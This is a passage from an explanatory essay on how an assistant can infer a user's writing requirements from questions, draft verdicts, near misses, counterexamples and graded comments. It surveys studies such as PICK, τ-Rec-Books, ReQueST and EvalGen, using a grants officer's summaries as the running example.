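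The participants produced the work themselves, so their role was closer to the assistant's than to the officer's. The experiment suggests that an assistant should produce several different drafts before asking the user to judge any of them. Language models may not fixate for the same reasons as people, but the untrained Qwen's tendency to revise one draft looks much like the behaviour that worried Dow and colleagues. The evidence about users comes from the interface study described earlier, in which people criticised a design more freely when they saw it among three.

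How much the drafts should differ depends on what the assistant is trying to find out. An officer who has no view yet will learn little from pairs of drafts that differ in a single feature, which were suggested earlier for tacit requirements. But drafts can also vary too much. Kim and colleagues found that their models' options were often too alike to help, yet in the article task the trained models varied conventions that every article had to follow, which limited their performance.

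Reading time also limits how many candidates the assistant can show. A user can manage three one-page summaries but not three forty-page reports. For a long report, the assistant could instead show three versions of the opening paragraph, which would let the user judge the tone but not notice that a later section was missing.

### When showing becomes a habit

Generating a draft is now so easy that many systems do it whatever the user already knows. Ram and colleagues reviewed interactive AI systems and found that designers usually have the system produce something for the user to react to, whichever kind of gap they assume in the user's intent. Ram and colleagues call recognition a "universal fallback even when intent is already well formed".

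They discuss VIVID, a system in which a teacher who already knows the point a dialogue should make chooses among four generated dialogues. This is easy if one of the four fits, but the teacher can't supply a missing one at this step. The officer would face the same problem if the assistant kept showing her drafts to find out what belongs near the top. She might wait several rounds for a draft that puts the sum requested there, when she could have told the assistant in three words. Each unnecessary draft could also influence requirements she hasn't formed yet.

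Ram and colleagues distinguish diagnostic questions, which recover an answer the user already has, from exploratory questions, which help the user form one. The CASEbot system, for example, uses open conversation to turn a vague health question into a well-specified experiment that people can run on themselves. This limits the DiscoverLLM rule that a broad question doesn't help a user whose requirement is unformed. A person may work out what she wants while talking, whereas DiscoverLLM's simulated user forms the requirement only after the assistant mentions it.

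Most systems in the review use one method from start to finish. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system should instead offer varied candidates while the user is unsure, ask about open details as preferences become clearer, and confirm its understanding once the user has a stable aim. They have not tested this sequence.

### Matching the method to the requirement

An assistant doesn't know in advance which kind of requirement is missing, so it makes sense to start with whatever is cheap. Suppose a question takes the user *a* seconds to answer, reading and judging a draft takes *r* seconds, and a useful answer saves one draft. If *q* is the chance of a useful answer, asking first saves time on average when

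*q* × *r* > *a*, or *q* > *a* / *r*.

If a question takes 10 seconds and a page takes 90, asking is worthwhile when *q* exceeds 1/9, so the assistant should ask the officer even if she probably can't answer. If she can judge a logo in two seconds, the threshold rises to 5, and since *q* can't exceed 1, the assistant should show her the logo. The calculation leaves out the risk of a confident wrong answer, which is a reason to check what she says against her later verdicts.

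What she does when the assistant asks a specific question helps it choose the next step.

| Her response | Likely requirement | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| She answers promptly, and her verdicts agree | Unexpressed | Record the answer and ask about related details |
| She can't explain, or explains wrongly, but her verdicts are consistent | Tacit | Show pairs of drafts that differ in one feature, then propose a rule for her to confirm |
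| She doesn't know, and her verdicts waver | Unformed | Show several different drafts together, then narrow the choice with specific questions |
| She doesn't mind, and accepts either version | None | Choose a sensible default and stop asking |

The case for asking about unexpressed requirements is the best supported, because such questions helped predict real people's later judgements in the GATE experiments. The film conversations described earlier also support it, since people stated far more requirements in answer to a question than after a suggestion. Based on the *ReqElicitGym* results, the assistant also needs a list of topics that includes style. It should ask before showing the first draft, since afterwards the officer may describe what she has just read rather than what she wants.

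The evidence is less direct for tacit requirements, because none of the experiments above compared paired drafts with questions on a requirement known to be tacit. The experiments with stockings and jam give reasons to trust people's verdicts over their explanations, and when a participant accepted a ".edu" address, a concrete case corrected a stated rule.

When users haven't yet formed a requirement, it makes sense to show them varied drafts because they have no answer to give, but the evidence for doing so is weak. Much of DiscoverLLM's result is built into its simulator's assumptions, the result of its human study depended on about one person, and Dow and colleagues studied designers rather than clients. The precautions described earlier, such as random order, matter most here because the assistant's influence is greatest.

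Buddy matched Claude Code's quality while asking far fewer questions, which supports using defaults, though the result comes only from simulated users. A wrong default does little harm when the officer can see it on the page and change it. The assistant should ask about details she won't notice, such as which of an applicant's accounts a figure came from.

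## How much does a rejected candidate reveal?

When the grants officer can't explain what is wrong with a draft, the assistant has only her verdict, and it usually learns much more from a yes than from a no. She accepts a summary only if it meets all her criteria, so a yes means the draft contains everything she requires and nothing she forbids. From a rejection, the assistant learns only that the draft failed at least one criterion. If the rejected summary left out the sum requested, quoted the applicant and ran to 500 words, the fault could be any of these or something the assistant hasn't considered.

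More generally, a verdict rules out every specification under which the officer would have given the opposite verdict. A rejection therefore rules out the specifications that the draft meets, which may be only a few of those she might have.

### Thirty-two possible specifications

Suppose a summary may or may not do each of five things: put the sum near the top, discuss risks, quote the applicant, list other funders and give a timetable. The officer either requires or forbids each one, so she has one of 2⁵ = 32 possible specifications, and the assistant has no reason to favour any of them.

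Information theorists measure the value of an answer in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The assistant needs five bits to get from 32 specifications to one. Any draft meets exactly one of the 32. If the officer accepts it, the assistant gains all five bits at once. If she rejects it, 31 specifications remain, and the gain is log₂(32/31), or about 0.046 bits. She accepts with a probability of 1/32, so the average gain is

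(1/32) × 5 + (31/32) × 0.046 ≈ 0.20 bits.

If the user judged each feature separately, the assistant would gain five bits from a single draft. If she only accepted or rejected each draft as a whole, it would have to show her 16.5 drafts on average to get one accepted, and she might reject as many as 31 first.

This example is unusually hard because the officer cares about all five features. If she cared about only two, she would accept one draft in four, and the first bare verdict would provide 0.81 bits of information even though the assistant didn't know which two mattered. A bare verdict provides the most information, one bit, when the officer is equally likely to accept or reject.

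### Near misses

The officer's acceptance of a draft shows that its five features are acceptable together, but not which ones she requires. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be required or optional. The assistant can then change one or more features and show her the revised draft.

| Features changed | Chance she accepts | Bits from an acceptance | Bits from a rejection | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
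| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

When a candidate changes only one feature, a rejection shows that the user objects to that change. When it changes two, she may object to either or both. Changing five features one at a time is enough to find out which of them she requires.

Patrick Winston used this idea in an early program that learned concepts from examples, described in his MIT thesis *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). The program learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks. A teacher first showed it an arch and then a *near miss*, an arrangement that fails to be an arch in one respect. Winston explains two near misses in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, recorded in 2010. In one, the uprights don't support the block on top, so the program marks support as essential.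 In the other, the uprights touch, so the program records that they must not touch. Winston points out that the program learns "something definite from a single example", without needing 10,000 trials.

Further examples of arches instead make the program loosen its definition to include them. A teaching version from the University of Edinburgh keeps two descriptions, one that starts as a copy of the first arch and one that starts empty. It prompts for more arches and near misses until the two descriptions match.

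Winston's teacher knew what an arch was and could choose suitable near misses. An assistant doesn't know the officer's specification, so it can't tell beforehand whether a changed draft will be a near miss or another acceptable one. It learns something either way, as long as it changed only one thing. Changing only one thing can be difficult with text. For example, removing the paragraph on risks also makes the summary shorter.

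Testing one change at a time can also mislead when criteria are linked. Suppose the officer wants either a timetable or a list of milestones, and the accepted draft has both. She accepts a version without the timetable and another without the milestones. The assistant concludes that both are optional and leaves out both next time, and she rejects the draft.

### Asking about a rule instead of a draft

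The assistant could also describe what it thinks the officer wants and ask whether the description is right. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) worked out how much a learner can gain from different kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether one example belongs to the concept, which is the same as asking for a verdict on a candidate. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule and, if it is wrong, receives a *counterexample*, a case that the rule classifies wrongly.

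Angluin gives the example of a learner trying to work out when one poker hand beats another. The learner proposes that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. One counterexample is a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the rule but loses. Another is a hand with nothing better than a queen against one with nothing better than a jack, where the first hand wins without fitting the rule.

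Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs. Angluin proved that with only yes-or-no answers, the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions to identify a specification that fixes all *n* features, whether the questions are about single candidates or whole rules. For five features that is 31 questions, as many as the drafts the officer might reject.

With counterexamples, the learner can start from a rule that contains every possible demand and remove the wrong ones. Five features give ten demands, since each feature could be required or forbidden. No summary can satisfy all ten. Suppose the officer requires the sum near the top, forbids quotations and has no preference about the other three features.

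| Summary she offers as a counterexample | Demands left in the rule |
|---|---|
| Sum, risks, funders and timetable, no quotation | Sum, risks, funders, timetable, no quotation |
| Sum and funders only | Sum, funders, no quotation |
| Sum only | Sum, no quotation |

Each time she gives a counterexample, the assistant removes every requirement that her summary doesn't meet. It has the right rule after three counterexamples, and with five features it never needs more than six. The rule is always too strict until it is right, so every counterexample is a summary she would accept.

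The method can also handle linked criteria such as "a timetable or milestones", but may take much longer. Angluin's upper limit on the number of queries is (2*n* + 1)ᵏ, where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the most features one demand can mention. For five features, the limit is 11 queries when each demand mentions one feature and 121 when it can mention two.

Angluin doubted that experts could answer equivalence queries correctly. An officer who reads "sum near the top, no quotation" may agree because she can't think of an exception at that moment. Angluin suggested instead having the expert judge randomly drawn cases and checking whether the rule gives the same verdicts. By her formula, the first rule the assistant proposes must match 37 of the officer's verdicts in a row to give 95% confidence that it misjudges fewer than 10% of cases. The officer has to read 37 summaries instead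 of inspecting a rule and imagining where it might fail.

Angluin also saw that membership queries can be hard to construct. To get a radiologist's verdict on one feature of a tumour, for example, a program has to produce a realistic X-ray with exactly that feature. Language models have largely solved this problem for written work, but the assistant still has to check that the model changed nothing else.

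### Rejections that come with a direction

People often add a word or two to a rejection, such as "shorter" or "less formal". Recommender-system researchers call this *critiquing*, and Chen and Pu surveyed the methods in 2012. Narasimhan and Narasimhan use the term for stating a requirement only after seeing a suggestion, as some people did in the film conversations described earlier.

A rejection reveals much more if the user also says which way to change the draft. Suppose the officer has one of 15 equally likely lengths in mind, from 100 to 800 words in steps of 50, and the assistant shows her a draft of 450 words. If she only rejects it, 14 lengths remain, but if she adds "shorter", only seven do. Including the direction raises the average information in her response from 0.35 to 1.29 bits. If she gives a direction each time and the assistant always tries the middle remaining length,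 it reaches the right one within four drafts.

The calculation assumes that length is what bothers her, but she could easily be blaming length for another fault. A repetitive summary may feel too long at 300 words when one without repetition would be fine at 450. The assistant can check by cutting the draft to 300 words without changing its tone or order. If she accepts the result, "shorter" was enough guidance. If she still wants it shorter at 200 words, the assistant should suspect another fault.

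### Examples on which rival rules disagree

Another way to learn more from a bare verdict is to start with a few plausible rules and ask the user only about examples on which the rules disagree. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that does this for rules in formal languages such as regular expressions, the patterns programs use to decide which strings of characters to accept.

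Such patterns are hard to check by reading. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for dates in day-month-year order, and GPT-5 returns a pattern whose first number cannot exceed 12, so it puts the month first. A developer could easily miss this when reading the pattern but would have no trouble recognizing 25-12-2025 as a valid date.

PICK has a language model generate roughly four patterns from the user's description. It computes strings that some patterns match and others don't, and shows the user two strings at a time. The user accepts each string, rejects it or marks it "unsure". When the user accepts a string, every pattern that matches it gets an upvote and every other pattern gets a downvote. When the user rejects a string, every pattern that matches it gets a downvote, but the others get no upvote, so a pattern can't win just because the others failed. PICK drops a pattern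 after two downvotes and continues until one pattern with enough upvotes remains or no patterns are left.

Prasad and colleagues give a sample run for Unix file paths, with four patterns labelled R1 to R4.

| String | Verdict | Patterns that match | Downvotes so far (R1, R2, R3, R4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | R1, R4 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| ../a/ | Accept | R2, R4 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| /a | Accept | R1, R4 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
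| // | Reject | R1 | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

By the last step, only R1 and R4 were left. PICK had chosen a string on which they disagreed, so the user's rejection eliminated R1 and left R4. If the user eliminates every pattern, she can reword the description, and PICK immediately applies her earlier verdicts to the new patterns.

To test PICK, the researchers recruited people online who had programming experience, 50 in each condition. The control group chose from a list of patterns without seeing any examples. The other two groups judged examples, and only one of them could see the list. The researchers repeated the experiment with access-control policies, which are rules for who may do what with which files or equipment. The table gives the percentage of participants who reached the right answer.

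| Problem | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list shown | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting policy | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Grading policy | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Technology policy | 46 | 60 | 64 |

People who judged examples did better on every problem, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of the 14 comparisons with the control group. Showing the list made no significant difference. Experience did little to prevent mistakes, since none of the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions solved both the first problem and the dates problem.

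None of the patterns offered for dates was correct, so participants succeeded by rejecting them all. Some of these successes may have come from inconsistent verdicts that happened to eliminate every pattern. On the access-control problems, where a correct policy was available, people who judged examples also eliminated every option two to four times as often as the control group. Even so, someone left with no answer knows that something has gone wrong, whereas someone who picks a subtly wrong policy may not find out until it fails.

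In a third study, 50 people used PICK to choose among formulae in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later". The study did not assume they knew the logic, and they chose correctly 56% of the time. People trained in the logic had scored 43% and 44% on the same three problems in earlier studies, but they had to write the formula themselves, while PICK's users only had to identify the correct one in a set that included it.

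PICK's cautious voting rules increase the number of verdicts it needs. With nine possible formulae, four error-free verdicts could be enough if each one halved the remaining set, but participants who reached the right answer needed a median of 14. In these studies PICK required two downvotes to drop a formula and four upvotes to select one, and the examples couldn't always split the set evenly.

For the officer's summaries, no program can compute where two rules such as "plain language" and "short sentences" disagree. The assistant could still write a draft that satisfies one rule and breaks the other, such as a page of short sentences full of accounting terms. The officer would also need to judge the draft quickly. Prasad and colleagues did not extend PICK to database queries, partly because users may struggle to tell whether a table of results is right. A page of prose takes longer to judge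 than a string, so the assistant might do better to test rival rules on single paragraphs.

### When the user never states a requirement

PICK's users can say what they want from a string. Narasimhan and Narasimhan built *τ-Rec-Books* to measure how assistants perform when users withhold some requirements. They wrote 150 book requests, each with fixed requirements about genre, language, country of origin or year of publication. Each request has three versions, which differ only in when a simulated user discloses the requirements. The assistants search a catalogue of 20,000 books.

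| Condition | What the simulated user discloses | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Every requirement at the start | 0.975 |
| Mixed | One at the start and the rest if asked | 0.756 |
| Hidden | At least one never, but she accepts or rejects each book proposed | 0.283 |

The averages cover four language models, two search tools and only those requests that at least one book could satisfy. In the mixed condition, assistants failed mainly because they didn't ask about unstated requirements. When instructed to ask, all four models succeeded at least 93% of the time.

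Questions can't recover a hidden requirement, so the assistant has to propose books and learn from the user's reactions. In 78% of failed attempts, it recommended a book without proposing it first, and in half of those it hadn't proposed any book at all. One user wanted young-adult science fiction published no later than 2001 but wouldn't reveal the "young adult" requirement. After 93 searches, the DeepSeek model proposed *I, Robot*, which she rejected. It then recommended *Fahrenheit 451*, which isn't a young-adult book either, without checking with her.

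Despite these failures, the verdicts contained enough information to solve most of the satisfiable hidden tasks. Narasimhan and Narasimhan also wrote two simple programs that use no language model. Both ask one question about every field and then search for books that meet the stated requirements. One proposes the matches from most to least popular, and it solved 84 of the 135 satisfiable hidden tasks. The other uses each rejection to shorten a list of possible hidden requirements, and it solved 129, with a median of three proposals per success.

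The second program relies on how the simulated user refuses to answer. When she says she would "rather not say" more about genre, the program infers that she has a hidden genre requirement and lists the possible genres (say, six). It proposes only books that meet her stated requirements, so if she rejects one, the program can rule out all of that book's genres.

| Genres of the proposed book, besides science fiction | Verdict | Hidden genres still possible |
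|---|---|---|
| None proposed yet | None | Adventure, comedy, fantasy, horror, mystery, young adult |
| Adventure, horror, mystery | Rejected | Comedy, fantasy, young adult |
| Comedy, fantasy | Rejected | Young adult |
| Young adult | Accepted | Young adult |

The program always proposes the book that fits the most remaining possibilities. Its first proposal fits three possible genre requirements, so a rejection removes all three. In the example with 32 specifications, each draft satisfied only one, so a rejection removed only one. The real program also considers pairs of hidden values, and it stops without a recommendation when no book fits any remaining possibility. As a result, it correctly recommended nothing in 13 of 15 hidden tasks that no book could satisfy, compared with 2 for the program that chooses by popularity.

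An acceptance can end the search before the assistant knows the requirement. If the reader had accepted the first book, she would have had something to read, but three genres would still have been possible. That is enough if she only needs one recommendation. But the officer needs another summary next month, so the assistant has reason to keep testing after she accepts one.

Better instructions helped the language models only partly. On a smaller set of hidden tasks, models told to propose a book before recommending it succeeded 48% to 62% of the time, about as often as the program that goes by popularity (60%). When the instructions also explained what a refusal and a rejection meant, the models succeeded 71% to 83% of the time. The program that eliminates possibilities solved every task. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the models failing to keep track of what each rejection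 rules out, which an ordinary program can do for them.

Elimination is easier in the benchmark than it would be with the officer. The simulated user never gives a wrong verdict, and her refusals reveal which field to investigate. A person with a tacit requirement can't refuse to discuss it, because she doesn't know that it concerns tone rather than order. The catalogue also records every feature that matters. Narasimhan and Narasimhan exclude matters of taste and haven't validated their simulated user against real people.

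### Mistaken verdicts

Strict elimination is risky when users make mistakes. If the officer rejects a good draft because she is tired, the assistant rules out her true specification and never returns to it. PICK therefore requires two downvotes to eliminate a pattern. In early trials, one was enough, and many participants eliminated every pattern.

Probabilities offer a more flexible solution. The assistant gives each specification a probability and raises or lowers it after every verdict. Suppose the officer gives the wrong verdict on one draft in ten, and the assistant shows her the first draft from the example with 32 specifications. She accepts it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the draft really meets her specification:

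(0.9 × 1/32) / (0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 31/32) = 0.225.

Her acceptance raises the probability that the draft is right from about 3% to 22.5%. It would be proof if she never made mistakes, but the draft was so unlikely to be right that a mistaken yes is still more probable than a correct one. A second acceptance would raise the probability to 72% if it were independent of the first, but she may remember her first verdict. She is also less likely to accept a draft by mistake if it has several faults.

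Such mistakes matter less when only one feature changes. If a feature is equally likely to be required or optional, one rejection of a draft that lacks it raises the probability that the officer requires it from 50% to 90%. This is another reason to prefer near misses once she has accepted a draft.

Users can also decline to judge. PICK ignores "unsure" when it counts votes, and *Malicious Omissions and Errors* extends Angluin's framework to users who sometimes reply "I don't know". Neither treats the reply as evidence about what the user wants. Such a reply from the officer may mean that she hasn't formed the requirement yet. If so, it would be too early to show her more near misses on that feature.

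### Showing expected failures on purpose

All these methods depend on which candidates the user sees. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) studied this choice for agents such as a simulated racing car. If such an agent learns by trial and error, it may have to crash before anyone can tell it that crashing is bad. The paper's method, ReQueST, instead generates imaginary behaviour for the user to judge before the agent acts. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, which gives the program more to learn from than a single verdict on the whole drive.

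ReQueST trains several models to predict the user's labels and searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the user. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for the officer.

| Behaviour it looks for | Purpose | Equivalent for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction models disagree most about it | Settle what is uncertain | A draft with the risks in a footnote |
| The models rate it highest | Catch bad behaviour that the models mistake for good | The draft that best fits the rules inferred so far |
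| The models rate it lowest | Confirm what counts as a failure | A draft that repeats all the applicant's praise |
| It is least like anything shown before | Cover neglected cases | A summary laid out as a table |

By the earlier arithmetic, showing a draft that the officer will almost certainly reject usually reveals little. If the assistant is 95% sure of a rejection, her verdict gives it only 0.29 bits on average. Reddy and colleagues still include expected failures, though they don't claim these are the most informative behaviour to show. Their reason is that ordinary behaviour contains few unsafe examples, and the models learn better from a more balanced set. An assistant that has shown only good drafts may have the same problem, since it has seen little of what the officer won't accept.

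In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started beside the goal in training and beside the trap in the test. Methods that learned only from the agent's actual movements did not learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST could request a label for any position, so its model identified every unsafe one and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to make this ability decisive. ReQueST also beat the alternatives at recognising handwritten digits and at car racing. In all three experiments, however, a program simulated the user and labelled every example correctly.

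ReQueST has a setting that balances how informative its examples are against how realistic they are. In the experiment with the trap, it had to be able to show positions that the agent couldn't have reached from its starting point. In car racing, it did best when it showed only realistic driving, and Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unrealistic examples hard to interpret and label. Drafts involve the same trade-off. If the assistant distorts a summary to isolate one feature, the officer may reject it because it reads strangely, and the assistant will draw the wrong conclusion about the feature.

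## How are grades and comments turned into written criteria?

After a few rounds, the assistant has accepted and rejected drafts, some with comments. It can use them to write the next summary, but without a written rubric, the grants officer can't check what it has concluded from them, and a colleague who takes over from her can't apply those conclusions. Two methods for turning judgements into written criteria are decades older than language models, and neither involves asking people what they want in general.

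### How two cases differ from a third

The American psychologist George Kelly introduced the *repertory grid* in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955) to find out how his clients saw the people around them. The client first lists people who fill certain roles, such as a parent, a boss or a disliked teacher. The interviewer picks three of them and asks how two are alike but different from the third. The client might say that two are easygoing and the other is tense. Kelly called this contrast a *construct*. The client then rates everyone on the list from easygoing to tense, and the interviewer picks another three.

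Engineers borrowed the grid in the 1980s to build expert systems, programs that apply an expert's rules. John Boose of Boeing reported in 1984 that a program using the grid could interview an expert and produce a first prototype in one to two hours.

The assistant could show the officer three summaries and ask Kelly's question. She might answer that two "sound like us" and the third "sounds like the charity", even though all she could say about the river summary was that it didn't read right. She would then rate six drafts from 1 to 5 on this contrast, on another she has named, and on whether she would send them to the trustees.

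| Contrast (1 to 5) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds like us – like the charity | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Short sentences – long sentences | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Would send – would not send | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The differences between the first row and the last add up to 3, and those between the second and the last add up to 9. Reversing the sentence-length scale, in case she prefers long sentences, still gives 9. Her criteria therefore seem to include whose voice the summary is in, but not sentence length.

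All three rows come from her, which is a weakness. Once she dislikes a draft, she may decide that it sounds like the charity, just as the readers of Updike's novel wrongly thought the messy crib had an effect. The assistant can reduce this risk by having someone else rate the drafts for voice without seeing her verdicts.

### Tracing a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

In the mid-1970s Randall Davis, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that helped doctors correct an expert system called MYCIN. MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Davis described the program in his 1976 thesis and in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979).

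A doctor ran MYCIN on a case and said which of its conclusions was wrong. If MYCIN had left out a bacterium that she thought likely, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules that could have led to it and why each had failed. She could correct one of those rules or add a missing one by typing it in English. TEIRESIAS then translated the new rule into MYCIN's format and back into English for her approval.

TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with the existing rules on the same subject. For example, most rules that mentioned the site of a culture and the type of infection also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. If the doctor's rule left that out, the program offered to add it. It then reran the case to see whether the conclusion had changed.

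The doctor only had to say what she knew about this patient that MYCIN had failed to use, not how she diagnosed infections in general. The case in front of her was the kind of cue that Simon's architect needed. But she had to put the rule into words. The officer could have done this for "put the sum near the top", but with the river summary she would have seen that something was wrong without being able to put it into words. TEIRESIAS also relied on the record MYCIN kept of every rule it used, and a language model leaves no such record when it writes a summary.

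### EvalGen

When users can't word a criterion themselves, a language model can suggest the wording. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that combines such suggestions with grades. It is for developers who use a language model to do the same task on hundreds of inputs and can't read every output. EvalGen produces a set of automatic checks, each of which passes or fails an output.

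1. GPT-4 reads the instructions that produced the outputs and suggests criteria in plain language. The developer edits them, and chooses whether a short program or a language model should check each one. Developers who prefer to look at outputs first can grade at least five before they see any suggestions.
2. GPT-4 writes several rival checks for each criterion, because any one of them may contain a bug or misread the criterion. EvalGen runs them all on the outputs.
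3. While the developer waits, she gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can add a reason for a thumbs-down.
4. When she stops, EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with her grades. She can set a limit on the share of good outputs that a check may fail.

EvalGen chooses which outputs the user grades. It gives each output a suspicion score by adding the pass rates of the checks that the output fails. An output that fails one check with a pass rate of 90% and another with a pass rate of 20% scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. A check that every output fails adds nothing, because its pass rate is zero. EvalGen alternates between outputs with high and low scores to get a mixture of bad and good ones. In a trial with 16 grades per task, Shankar and colleagues found that choosing outputs at random made the quality of the final checks much less predictable.

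Two figures measure how well a set of checks agrees with the grades. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The *false failure rate* (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. The appendix to the preprint combines them as

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR)).

Suppose the officer grades ten summaries, four bad and six good, and a check for unearned praise fails three of the bad ones and one of the good ones. Coverage is 3/4, or 75%, the false failure rate is 1/6, or about 17%, and alignment is

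(2 × 0.75 × 0.83) / (0.75 + 0.83) ≈ 0.79.

The formula is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both parts are high. A check that fails every summary or passes every summary scores 0. Adding a check can lower a set's alignment. If a second check catches the fourth bad summary but fails two more good ones, coverage rises to 100%, the false failure rate rises to 50%, and alignment falls to 0.67.

EvalGen can select the wrong check because a thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion a summary breaks. Suppose only one of the four bad summaries leaves out the sum requested. A flawless check for the sum has a coverage of 25% and an alignment of 0.40. A faulty version that also fails a second bad summary by accident has an alignment of 0.67, so EvalGen selects it. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately, which would solve this problem but take longer.

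Before testing EvalGen on other people, Shankar and colleagues compared it with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses the criteria without human help. One task was to extract medical facts from doctor-patient conversations without identifying the patient, and the other was to write product descriptions for online shops. SPADE had grades for every output, while EvalGen had 16 grades per task.

| | Medical facts, EvalGen | Medical facts, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
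|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better, with fewer checks and far fewer grades. One reason is that SPADE checked for things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical facts. But neither system did well. EvalGen's checks missed two-thirds of the bad medical outputs and failed 39% of the good product descriptions. The researchers also played the user in this test, so they chose the criteria themselves.

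### How grading changed the criteria

Nine people who build products with language models then spent up to 40 minutes each with EvalGen. The researchers supplied the task, which was to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. GPT-3.5 Turbo had done this for 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria, and one said the suggestions cured their writer's block. They were less happy with the checks. Asked whether the checks matched their grades, they gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7, with an average of 3.8.

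Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked them out by grading. The researchers named the result *criteria drift*, a change in a person's criteria caused by grading outputs. It took two forms, and the same five participants showed both.

In the first form, people added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. EvalGen made this awkward because they had to finish the whole process and start again to enter the new criterion. One participant who had begun by choosing criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another, who had begun by grading, found rules that the instructions to the model didn't mention.

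In the second form, people kept a criterion but changed what it meant. Two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how often exceptions occurred, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Others became unsure about a rule against extracting hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the output, while another wanted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hash sign and so matched only the second person's grades. The first person had worked out what the rule meant to them only after grading several outputs.

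The two forms need different treatment. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault may have held it all along and needed a reminder, in which case the rubric has become more complete. Relaxing "all" to "most" may also be an improvement, if the strict rule was careless. But the participants may instead have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage, and a rubric fitted to one model's weaknesses would accept avoidable errors from a better model. The grades are the same in both cases, but one way to tell them apart is to show the user an output that meets the strict version and ask whether she would still accept one that meets only the looser version.

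One participant said twice that they had graded an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades, when they didn't think it was bad. A thumbs-down like this records a criterion the person has already abandoned, and EvalGen will choose checks that enforce it. It would also distort the retest suggested earlier for the two trustees, because a person who deliberately sticks to old grades looks more reliable than one who grades honestly. The assistant should therefore tell the officer that she is free to contradict her earlier grades, and let her mark any draft she would have judged differently an hour ago. The next section covers the separate decision of whether to change the rubric as a result.

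People's grades were sometimes less reliable than the automated check. Five participants didn't trust themselves to grade criteria such as a word limit, which people judge badly by eye and a program can measure exactly. For such criteria, it makes more sense to correct the grade than the check.

### Can anyone fix the criteria beforehand?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle every criterion before people have judged some of the outputs, but a study of nine people working for 40 minutes can't establish that. The participants had volunteered in response to a Twitter post about this problem, and four of them didn't show either form of drift. Eight of the nine worked on the same task, which wasn't their own. A developer who has never cared about entities in tweets will naturally form some views while grading, but she may have more settled criteria for a product she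 has worked on for a year. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and that participants had too little time to go through the process repeatedly.

The preprint argues that more time probably wouldn't have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting to the outputs they saw and there are always new outputs. It compares this with courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. The argument is plausible, but the preprint doesn't test it. If the criteria change little after the first hour, a developer can finish her rubric in an afternoon. But she will have to revise it whenever she changes models if each new model produces new kinds of output, as the preprint suggests.

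Other evidence supports the weaker claim that people, even experts, often discover or change their criteria while judging. The dietitians described earlier thought of readability only once they had answers to read. *EverydayBench*'s curators settled their criteria before the scored runs, but they needed pilot results to do so. For some tasks, then, people can settle their criteria before the results that matter arrive if they have first seen enough similar results.

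### From comments to a rubric

A comment in the margin gives the assistant more information than a thumbs-down, because it points to a particular phrase and usually includes a reason. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a collection of such comments into a rubric. A language model reads the comments and drafts a list of criteria, each with four parts. The officer's criterion about praise might look like this.

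| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The summary describes how well the applicant's past work has gone |
| What to comment on | Praise that the summary states as fact without saying who said it |
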